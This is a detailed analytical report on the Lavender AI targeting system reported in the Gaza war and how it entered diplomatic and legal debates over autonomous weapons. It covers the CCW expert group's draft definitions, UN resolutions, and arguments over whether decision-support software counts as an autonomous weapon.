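# The Lavender Report in International Debates on Autonomous Weapons and Military AI

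## What the Lavender report said and how it reached diplomats

Lavender is a data system that Israeli military intelligence has used in the Gaza war, which began in October 2023. The public first learned of it on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham's sources alleged that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants whom it could bomb, and that officers often approved a target after checking it for a few seconds. The army denies these allegations.

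Diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapon systems (AWS), meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. People dispute whether Lavender is an AWS, since the army and its critics agree that a person approved the strikes. It is more often called an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), software that uses AI to inform a military decision but leaves the decision to a person.

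### What the six officers alleged

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and worked with AI to produce targets. The officers said that in earlier wars the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was allowed to kill at home even with civilians present, and that an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people, the army decided, they said, to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. Analysts could work through a few dozen names by hand, but not tens of thousands.

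The officers said Lavender filled that gap. A military data science team trained it on information about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant. Officers set the rating above which a person became a potential target. Abraham's examples of such characteristics are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. He takes them from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a machine of this kind but does not name Lavender.

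Three figures from the report recur in later debate, and each is narrower than it sounds.

The first is 37,000, the number of people Lavender had marked. Four of the six officers gave it. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., described it as a peak. He said the total depended on the definition of a Hamas operative, and that at looser settings the list included many police and civil defence workers. The figure doesn't measure how many people the army attacked. For comparison, The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) puts pre-war American and Israeli estimates of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members.

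The error rate of about 10% comes from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. On that basis, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists wholesale. But the result depends on what the checkers counted as a link, and one source complained that the training data included civil defence workers. B. also said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. One would expect the error rate to be higher at a lower threshold, and one early sample cannot establish what it was.

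The 20-second figure comes only from B., who spent that long on each suspected junior militant to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. added that permission to bomb still required an examination of collateral damage, so the figure describes only the check on the target's identity. Even so, it is the most damaging of the three. If B.'s account is right, nothing in the procedure would have caught a civilian man whom the software had marked in error. B. said such errors happened often, typically when a militant had handed his phone to a son or brother.

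The report also describes two other systems. The Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets; +972 and Local Call had already written about it in November 2023. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on a target list. When one of them enters his family home, it alerts a targeting officer, who then marks the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

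Some of the gravest allegations concern decisions by army commanders rather than software. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Three said that it used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save expensive guided bombs. If the allegations are true, these decisions would have killed many civilians even with a flawless target list.

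### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and that an analyst must examine each target independently. It went further in its answer to the Guardian, writing that what the newspaper called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which held no list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

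On 18 June 2024 the army published a longer statement about both Habsora and Lavender, which it last updated in October 2026. The IDF (2024) describes Habsora as a tool that combines large amounts of data and suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects information on operatives of armed groups in Gaza. The army says neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. It says an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after that particular strike has been assessed for proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive). The army says its procedures forbid approving strikes by category.

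The two sides agree that Lavender exists, that it holds data on alleged militants, and that people decide whether to strike. They disagree about whether it rates people and how analysts used its output.

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and stressed that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture and its slides. In the passages Abraham reports, the officer did not call the tool Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it uses no AI to predict who is a militant.

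The dispute over practice is harder to settle. The June statement mostly sets out what the army's regulations require. The officers described what their superiors told them to do in the autumn of 2023, and an army can waive its rules under pressure. But six officers cannot speak for every targeting room, and the public cannot check their recollections.

### What others have confirmed

The Lavender report has less independent confirmation than the volume of coverage suggests. The Guardian's parallel account is not independent of it, because Abraham's team shared the same six testimonies with the newspaper before publication. The Guardian's own reporters added that, according to several sources, officers in previous wars discussed each human target and a legal adviser then signed off on it. This supports the claim that the procedure had changed.

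In September 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, the Gospel and the army's tool for monitoring evacuations. It drew on official statements, interviews and material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. It also drew on press reports, so its assessment is only partly independent of Abraham's. In December the Washington Post published its own investigation. In the version that the NZ Herald reprinted, an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems, and the army said that the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, reported that an analyst vets the Gospel's recommendations. These accounts confirm that the software makes recommendations, but they do not show how carefully anyone checked Lavender's in the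 first weeks of the war.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in mid-2024 by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. That still seems right. Lavender's existence and general purpose are beyond reasonable doubt, but the three famous figures depend on the officers' testimony.

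### The three forums

The oldest of the international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with more than 120 member states, including Israel and Palestine. Its members discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group's reports are not binding, but if CCW members turned its work into a protocol, the protocol would bind the states that joined it. In April 2024 a protocol looked distant, and *Vienna Conference*, by the campaign group Article 36, described a "political deadlock".

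The UN General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each and decides by majority. No state has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. In 2023 it adopted resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of states and others for a 2024 report, as Reaching Critical Will's *WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* recounts.

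REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Spain in 2026. Governments, companies and researchers attend. The summits have no fixed membership and hold no votes. The hosts prepare a non-binding text, and each government chooses whether to endorse it. The texts cover military AI in general, so a system like Lavender falls within their scope whether or not it counts as a weapon.

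These diplomatic efforts were under way before Lavender was known outside Israel's intelligence services. Klare (2024), in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, listed an American conference in March, an Austrian one planned for April and a General Assembly debate due in the autumn. The GGE had already held its first session of the year, and its Chair happened to send out the programme for the coming months on 3 April, the day Abraham's investigation appeared. It included informal consultations in May and June on how to define autonomous weapons and how the law of armed conflict applies to them, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*.

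### April 2024

The first reaction from the top of the UN came within two days, when Secretary-General António Guterres said at a press encounter on 5 April that he was "deeply troubled by reports" that the Israeli bombing campaign used AI to identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas. His remarks, published as *Secretary-General's press encounter on Gaza* (Guterres, 2024), named neither Lavender nor +972. An AFP story, which the Jamaica Observer ran as *UN chief 'deeply troubled' by reports Israel using AI* (2024), set the remark beside +972's findings. Given the timing, AFP was very probably right to connect them.

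On the same day in Geneva, the 47-member UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 55/28, also non-binding, on the Occupied Palestinian Territory. In paragraph 28, the Council condemned Israel's use of explosive weapons in populated areas of Gaza and the use of AI "to aid military decision-making" where this may contribute to international crimes. The vote was 28 to 6, with 13 abstentions. The United States and Germany voted against the resolution, and the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the GGE, abstained.

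The clause was written before the Lavender report appeared, so it was not the Council's response to it. The draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024), is dated 26 March, eight days before the investigation was published, and its paragraph 27 has the same wording. The sponsors orally revised other passages before the vote, which took place two days after the report appeared. The clause moved down one number, but its wording did not change.

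The Gospel is the likelier background to the clause. +972 and Local Call had investigated it in November 2023, and the American press covered it widely. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), for example, reported in mid-December that the Israeli military said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time. Anyone drafting a text on Gaza in March 2024 could have known this. The link is still an inference, because the sponsors named no system and cited no source for the clause. The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2024) shows that Pakistan's delegate introduced the draft without mentioning AI. Israel's ambassador objected that the text denied Israel the right to protect its people, and the American delegate objected that it drew conclusions about the conduct of the war without sufficient evidence, but neither addressed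 the AI clause.

Lavender also reached the UN through a group of independent human rights experts, who advise the organization but do not speak for its member states. On 15 April they condemned what UN News' *News in Brief 15 April 2024* (2024) called the "alleged use" of AI to select targets in Gaza. According to a summary in the incident database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the experts named both the Gospel and Lavender. That summary, *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of their exact words.

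Campaigners brought the story to people who follow weapons talks professionally. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, covered the Council's resolution and the Lavender investigation one after the other in its *April 2024 E-News* (2024). Readers could easily take the two for cause and effect when they appear together like this. Palestine paired them again in a working paper for CCW members, which is in the document library of UNODA (2024), the UN's disarmament office.

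The "Humanity at the Crossroads" conference, which Austria had been preparing since before the report, met in Vienna on 29 and 30 April. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* counted 144 states and more than 1,000 participants, and called it the largest gathering on the subject outside the UN. Human Rights Watch (2024), which took part, noted that the foreign ministers of Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists Palestine among the speakers, but not Israel.

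The published conclusions of the Vienna conference show little sign that delegates had Lavender in mind. Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister and the conference's chair, spoke of this generation's "Oppenheimer moment". The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* reported that in his closing summary he found a "strong convergence" on prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or that are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating the rest. In the passages of the summary quoted by Stop Killer Robots, he warned against delegating the choice of targets to machines and called the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue". These passages could apply to Lavender, but they mention neither the system nor Gaza, and campaigners had been making the same argument for years.

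The summary was Austria's own document because the organisers had decided beforehand that states would not negotiate an outcome. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* by the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt had said the summary would also go to the UN Secretary-General, who was then collecting views for the General Assembly's report.

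## Whether a system like Lavender counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the most widely used definitions are similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes autonomous weapons as weapon systems that "select and engage" targets without human intervention (quoted in Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by its operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can attack without further input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for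 development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Both definitions depend on what the operator still does, not on how advanced the technology is. A landmine contains no AI, but nobody chooses its victim once it has been laid. Some experts therefore class landmines as AWS, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

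### Applying the definition

The table follows the account of Abraham's six officers because Lavender comes closest to being an autonomous weapon in their version. The army denies that Lavender rates people at all. Wolf (2025) bases the legal analysis in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* on much the same sequence, but warns that the facts behind it are disputed.

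| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may be attacked | No role | Commanders made every member of the armed wings a target |
| Marking individuals | Lavender rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 | Staff trained the software and set the threshold |
| Confirming the target | No role | An officer checked that the target was a man |
| Finding him | "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when he entered his home | An officer marked the house for bombing |
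| Approving the strike | No role for Lavender | Officers examined the expected civilian harm |
| Striking | No role | Forces dropped a bomb, often an unguided one |

Lavender clearly does not meet the "engage" part of the definition. It was not connected to a weapon, and people had to act at least twice between its output and an explosion. The bomb does not meet the definition either, because people directed it to its target.

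The "select" half is less clear. Sari shows that in military doctrine, selection is a process in which staff apply successive criteria to narrow a pool of candidates until they approve some for attack. If that is what selecting means, Lavender did much of it, narrowing a population of 2.3 million to as many as 37,000 names. But the standard definitions use "select and engage", so a system that only selects falls outside them. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, uses "identify, select, or engage". Under that wording, the main doubt about including Lavender would be whether a database can be a "weapon system".

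Blanchard and Bruun make a similar distinction. An AWS *executes* a targeting decision that people made earlier in general form, such as "attack vehicles of this type", while an AI-DSS *informs* a decision that a person then makes about a particular target. They divide the targeting cycle into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An AWS works only in the third phase, while an AI-DSS can work in any of them, though its use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. Lavender belongs to the listing phase and "Where's Daddy?" to the mission phase.

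An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, but when an AI decision-support system makes the same mistake, no attack follows until a person believes the output and acts on it. Most of the argument about Lavender is about how much protection that person provides.

### The case that existing law is enough

Some lawyers distinguished Israel's targeting software from autonomous weapons systems before Lavender was publicly known. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), published that February, discussed the army's tools separately from such weapons, as "nonweaponized" AI. In June, Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at the US military academy at West Point, applied the same view to Lavender in the institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

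Schmitt argues that a database bringing together everything known about a suspect reduces targeting errors. A modern army collects more intelligence than its analysts can read, and attackers hit the wrong people partly because someone overlooked or misrouted a report. The database also gives the analyst more time to think. IHL requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, so Schmitt suggests that an army might in some circumstances break the law by *not* using such a tool. In Schmitt's view, people make each decision that matters, and the law already binds them. If they accept the output without checking it, they violate existing rules, and the state is responsible.

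Schmitt replies that the 20-second check is one step in a long series, and that nobody can judge it without knowing how the software produced the name and what other officers did next. Wolf notes that Israel has made the same point, asking critics to look at the whole targeting process. The United States took a compatible view in a September 2025 working paper, cited by Sari, that analysed autonomous weapon systems as weapon systems that apply force, which would exclude a database. The paper concerned such systems in general, and Sari does not connect it with Lavender.

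Schmitt's legal reasoning is strong, but its factual premises are weaker. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses the software, and his description of Lavender as a database that neither predicts anything nor lists anyone is essentially the army's own. He also grants that +972's account, at face value, is "exceptionally troubling", so he isn't defending what the officers described. He argues that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, while it takes far more effort to establish the status of a person who may be taking part in hostilities but is not in a firefight. A suspected junior militant at home in the evening is much closer to the second case, so 20 seconds looks short for verifying him by Schmitt's own standard.

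Schmitt expects analysts to spend the saved time examining each target more carefully, but according to the officers, the army spent it on more targets.

### The case that decision support brings the same dangers

In April 2024 Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign against autonomous weapons, stated in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that Lavender is "not an autonomous weapon", because a human separately makes and carries out the decision to strike. It objected that the system shows the same problems as autonomous weapons: a loss of meaningful human control, and what it calls digital dehumanisation, the reduction of people to data points. It added that IHL requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which is hard to reconcile with ranking a whole population by behaviour.

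The statement ends by citing Lavender as evidence of the urgent need for a treaty on autonomy in weapons, but a treaty built on the standard definition would not apply to Lavender. The campaign has since changed its demands to cover such systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for UN talks that June, endorses the campaign's call for a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and treats this as separate from the treaty it wants on autonomous weapons systems. It classes Lavender as software that draws inferences from data.

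Some states have also objected to AI targeting without calling it an autonomous weapon. The states that voted for Human Rights Council resolution 55/28, drafted before the Lavender report, condemned Israel's use of AI "to aid military decision-making", a phrase that describes decision support.

The mechanism critics cite most often is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. They worry that an officer who sees a name with a high rating stops looking for reasons to doubt it, and that the rating does not show that the data behind it are poor. Human Rights Watch argues that such an officer applies the law to a picture of the situation that he cannot test. Schmitt answers that soldiers often err the other way, trusting instinct and experience over the machine, and that commanders in particular dislike giving up control.

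Both tendencies are plausible, and neither side offers measurements from Gaza. But automation bias may be the wrong explanation for what the officers reported. In Abraham's account, the army told them they could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. An officer could follow that instruction and approve a name even if he completely distrusted the machine. Training officers to be more sceptical of software would therefore help much less than changing the instruction.

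Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument about speed. Schmitt holds that the pace of battle affects how much checking the law can reasonably require. Human Rights Watch replies that an army may not create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. If the officers are right, they created much of the pressure in this case by loosening their criteria when targets ran short.

Blanchard and Bruun find that unreliable technology is a problem for both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems like Lavender, but that the two pose different difficulties for the people who use them. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon must foresee what it will do once it is out of reach, so the usual safeguards are limits on area, duration and target type, and a way to switch it off. These safeguards would not have helped a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. He needed an officer with the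 time, information and authority to reject the name.

In the proposed moratorium, "the basis" is ambiguous. If it means the sole basis, the Israeli army could claim to comply today, because it already says that Lavender may not be the sole basis for identifying a target. A wider meaning would also forbid the careful cross-checking that Schmitt describes.

### The case that a formal approval is no approval

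Other critics reject the classification itself. They argue that if officers approve whatever the software proposes, the software is making the decision. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as the worst case for decision support, in which speed and automation bias together turn an AI-DSS into a "de facto" AWS whose operator exercises only nominal oversight. They give a similar warning about the Gospel, which they say could "tip towards" automated targeting in function, even with a person formally in charge, unless the army designs its approval procedures well. Human Rights Watch likewise asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated de facto, although it does not call Lavender an AWS. The same concern was raised in Geneva in July 2024, in a phrase about "nominal human input".

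The idea is attractive because a 20-second check puts almost no limit on how many people an army can approve for attack. If officers had spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people Lavender had marked, the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At an hour each, it would have taken one person more than 18 years of full-time work. The short check would also have caught few errors. If the army's early sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no real link to Hamas, and a check on sex would have removed only the women among them.

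This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. Nobody has reported how many of the 37,000 people an officer reviewed or how many the army attacked, and the 20-second figure excludes the later examination of civilian harm.

The American Patriot air defence system, which Blanchard and Bruun use as their example, shows that the same equipment can change category. In manual mode, it detects and selects a target but a person must decide to fire, so it works more like decision support. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages the target without the operator, which makes it an AWS. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any line between the two categories may have to depend on how an army uses a system, including its configuration and the rules for authorising an attack.

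Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the operating procedure requires a person to approve each attack, so in practice it is a semi-autonomous weapon. If an army can make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by requiring human approval, it seems to follow that a system becomes autonomous when the army reduces that approval to a formality.

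The comparison with a Patriot in auto-fire mode is inexact, because a Patriot in that mode can fire without its crew. Lavender could produce names without human involvement, but it could not carry out a strike, and none of Abraham's sources described a mode in which it could. A closer comparison would be a Patriot in manual mode whose operator fires every time the system recommends it. Few people would call that missile autonomous, though most would call its operator negligent.

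A definition that depends on how carefully an officer thinks is very hard to apply from outside, since the same software could count as an autonomous weapon during one shift but not the next. Calling Lavender an autonomous weapon also draws attention away from the commanders who, according to the officers, set the threshold and waived the checks. The critics are right that approval can be worthless, but that seems a better reason to regulate approval than to reclassify the software.

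The argument would be stronger against a more integrated system. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire control, so that the software can point a weapon for the user. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), go further and propose that the American definition cover software that commands munitions, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They expect software to do this soon, and they want the United States to build such systems faster. Their definition would still exclude Lavender as the officers described it, but it would remove the objection that software cannot be a weapon. The wording of Directive 3000.09 may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update it within 90 days.

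### What depends on the label

The rules on attacks apply whether or not a system like Lavender counts as an autonomous weapon. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause excessive civilian harm, and must do everything feasible to verify the target. Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins well before an officer sees a name. It covers deciding who counts as a lawful target, deciding to use software to find such people, choosing the characteristics the software looks for, classifying each person, and locating him. On this view, the law governs a commander's decision to lower Lavender's threshold, and a more careful officer at the end of the process cannot make up for every earlier mistake.

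The label matters more for the duty to review a system before using it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. The duty plainly covers an AWS, which is a weapon, but whether it covers decision-support software is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that software that influences how an army uses its weapons is a "method". Lavender would probably count as a method, given how much it is alleged to have shaped the choice of targets. States have not systematically taken up the question. Israel has not joined the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty obligation.

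A review could have examined what counted as a Hamas operative in the training data and how the error rate changed with the threshold. The sample check the officers describe took place only after the war had begun.

Whether Lavender is classed as an autonomous weapon also determines which diplomats deal with the problem. The GGE's mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", and a state that wants to exclude Lavender from the group's discussions can cite that wording. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways states could respond and think the evidence could justify any of them.

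States could bring AI-DSS into the GGE's existing talks on autonomous weapons, building on the decade delegates have spent discussing how people and machines share targeting decisions. But the GGE has mostly avoided tying its work to any particular technology, so it might neglect problems specific to AI, such as the surveillance data behind a system like Lavender, and miss lessons from AI regulation in medicine or policing. It would also have to choose between covering every kind of decision support, which would make the talks very long or shallow, and covering only the software closest to a weapon. The narrower choice might well exclude Lavender, because it was used to draw up lists of targets.

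A separate process for AI-DSS would avoid that problem. States could create one within the General Assembly's disarmament committee or REAIM, or as an expert group attached to the GGE. They would need money, new expertise and probably years to agree on what it should cover. Because AI-DSS and autonomous weapons overlap in use, states could also end up with two contradictory sets of rules. Blanchard and Bruun nonetheless recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

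The easiest option is to write no specific rules for decision support and rely on general texts about military AI. This is flexible and lets governments avoid arguing about definitions. But such texts tend to lack detail, so a government could endorse a commitment to responsible use without accepting any rule on what an officer must check before approving a name.

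## Lavender in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The clearest mention of Lavender in the Geneva talks is in a Palestinian working paper dated 15 November 2024. Palestine submitted it under the agenda item on the GGE's work at the annual meeting of CCW members, which sets the GGE's mandate. The three-day meeting ended the same day, so other delegations had little time to respond.

### Palestine's working paper

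The State of Palestine (2024) presented Gaza as a "real-life case" of the use of AI and autonomous weapons. It complained that many states, including some that claim to champion regulation, were "more comfortable speaking in theoretical terms". It called the widespread use of the Gospel and Lavender the primary reason for the large number of civilian deaths. It asked for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons designed to target people, a moratorium on developing them until states agree on safeguards, and an arms embargo on Israel. Palestine wrote that it was raising the matter "again", having warned in successive GGE cycles that armies would test AI-powered systems on people in the Global South.

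The complaint about theoretical talk is fair, because the Chair's summary of the GGE session that August does not discuss any specific weapon that any army uses.

The paper is much weaker on classification. Palestine called Lavender an autonomous weapon without explaining why, and used the term so loosely that it covered quadcopters flown remotely by a person. It cited the Human Rights Council's April resolution but left out the phrase about aiding military decision-making, which describes Lavender far better than "autonomous weapon" does. It also gave no evidence for its claim about the main cause of civilian deaths. The accounts of the officers Abraham interviewed point at least as much to commanders' rules on how many bystanders a strike could kill.

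Israel's reported contributions to the talks concern drafting and do not answer the allegations about Lavender. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) reports that in August 2024 Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, because covering non-lethal force could draw the group into fields such as law enforcement. China and India made similar remarks, so Israel's position was hardly aimed at Palestine. But the narrower definition would have excluded part of Palestine's later complaint, since the November paper also covered the facial recognition systems that Israel uses in Hebron and East Jerusalem.

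Campaigners spoke about Lavender at length elsewhere, but in the GGE their statements were restricted. Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental groups would keep to their field of competence and make no accusations against CCW members. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the opening of the March 2026 session, records the Russian delegate describing this as the compromise from 2024 and 2025 and saying that it also applied to working papers. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took note, and the group confirmed the rules. The United Nations transcript of the final session, in August, shows that Russia repeated that a breach would make the decision void. A campaigner who accused Israel of misusing Lavender could therefore have put every observer group's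 right to speak in doubt.

Member states faced no such condition, but they had few natural opportunities to raise Lavender. The Chair skipped general statements in both 2026 sessions and went straight to the draft, and in March he asked delegations to avoid political statements outside the mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the November 2025 meeting of CCW members, a year after Palestine's paper, skipped its general debate and ended after 31 minutes.

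### The July 2024 draft

Whether a future treaty would cover Lavender depends mostly on the GGE's working definition of an autonomous weapon, which it calls a "characterisation". The Chair proposed one in July 2024 in his "rolling text", a set of draft elements for an instrument that he revised during the talks. GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024) reproduces it.

The first sentence followed the standard "select and engage" definition. The second extended it to weapon systems that require "only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without proper human judgement. The third excluded, among other things, remote-controlled munitions and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

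No source shows a connection between the phrase about nominal input and Abraham's investigation, although the phrase appeared less than four months after the investigation and closely fits the 20-second check. According to the GGE on LAWS summary, the Chair based the draft on states' proposals and discussions at the March session, their written answers to his questions, and consultations in May and June. The March session took place before the investigation. The summary does not mention Lavender or Gaza.

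Lavender by itself fell outside this draft. Whether one calls it a database or rating software, it is not a weapon system, so the draft's third sentence excluded it. The sentence on nominal input did not include it either, because that sentence also covered only weapon systems.

Including Lavender would require treating the whole strike chain (Lavender, the tracking software "Where's Daddy?", the aircraft and the bomb) as a single weapon system. The army could then be said to have activated this system when it set the rating threshold, and the officer's 20 seconds could be treated as nominal input. This reading is strained because the later human steps, from marking the house to dropping the bomb, would also have to count as nominal, and Abraham's sources did not allege that.

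The campaign group Article 36 supported the nominal-input sentence as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings. But in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), it also accepted the exclusion of systems that are not weapons, and quoted the ICRC's explanation that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". An officer working from Lavender's list knew the target's name, and tracking software later alerted the army when the man was at home. By the ICRC's test, Lavender therefore raised a different problem from the one the GGE was discussing.

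Article 36 made one comment that could apply to Lavender. It wrote that states must not permit any weapon system "or practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. Approving names from a list in 20 seconds is such a practice. The July draft, by contrast, prohibited only autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate control or human judgement.

### How the Chair dropped "nominal human input"

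The Chair presented four versions of the characterisation during the session of 26–30 August 2024 and left the nominal-input sentence out of the last one. According to his summary, some delegations said the sentence was open to different interpretations and that the group could discuss it elsewhere in the text, for instance under the prohibitions. Others wanted to keep it where it was, arguing that without it, a minimal human action after activation could exempt a weapon from the rules.

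Panama objected that most delegations in the room had supported the phrase, and that the Chair should not prefer "one very small group of states over the rest". Varella reports that Panama and Costa Rica also said the Chair had not included them in the consultations that led to the new version. Several delegations asked to return to the version of 27 August.

Neither the Chair nor Varella identifies the states that wanted the phrase removed. Varella names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of central parts of the text, but that does not show that any of them asked for this cut.

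The deletion changed little for Lavender. The delegations that defended the phrase were worried about a weapon that needs a person only to press a button, and Lavender was not such a weapon. But the deletion left open whether a formality counts as human intervention, the question that critics of the 20-second check most need answered. Palestine could have used the phrase to argue that Lavender belonged in the talks, but its paper, eleven weeks later, did not mention it.

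### The December 2025 draft

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists further versions that the Chair issued in November 2024 and in March, May and September 2025. On 18 December 2025 he circulated a text that restructured the definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under a new sub-paragraph, a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a person sets the target's parameters.

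The Chair explained the changes when the group met in March 2026. He had added "functionally" after it found broad support the previous September. He had put "identify" back because a number of delegations, which he did not name, held that identifying and selecting are distinct phases of targeting. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers at an online consultation in January objected to "identify" and doubted that the new sub-paragraph was enough to stop it from narrowing the definition.

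They had a point, because the verbs in the definition are joined by "and". On the natural reading, a system must identify, select *and* engage by itself, so each added verb excludes more systems. Adding "identify" therefore doesn't bring Lavender closer to the definition, even though finding possible militants is the task it automated most fully. The American bill S. 4697 uses "identify, select, or engage", so each added verb includes more systems.

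Lavender alone also fails the December test, because it contains no weapon. The strike chain comes closer to meeting this definition than the July 2024 one. A "combination" of weapons and components need not be a single machine, and staff who set Lavender's threshold were arguably only setting target parameters, which the sub-paragraph disregards. If the software had passed names straight to the tracking tool, and the tool had passed locations to an armed drone, the chain would easily fit the definition. In Gaza, however, officers carried information between the components, so it is doubtful that they were "functionally integrated", and in any case people carried out the engagement.

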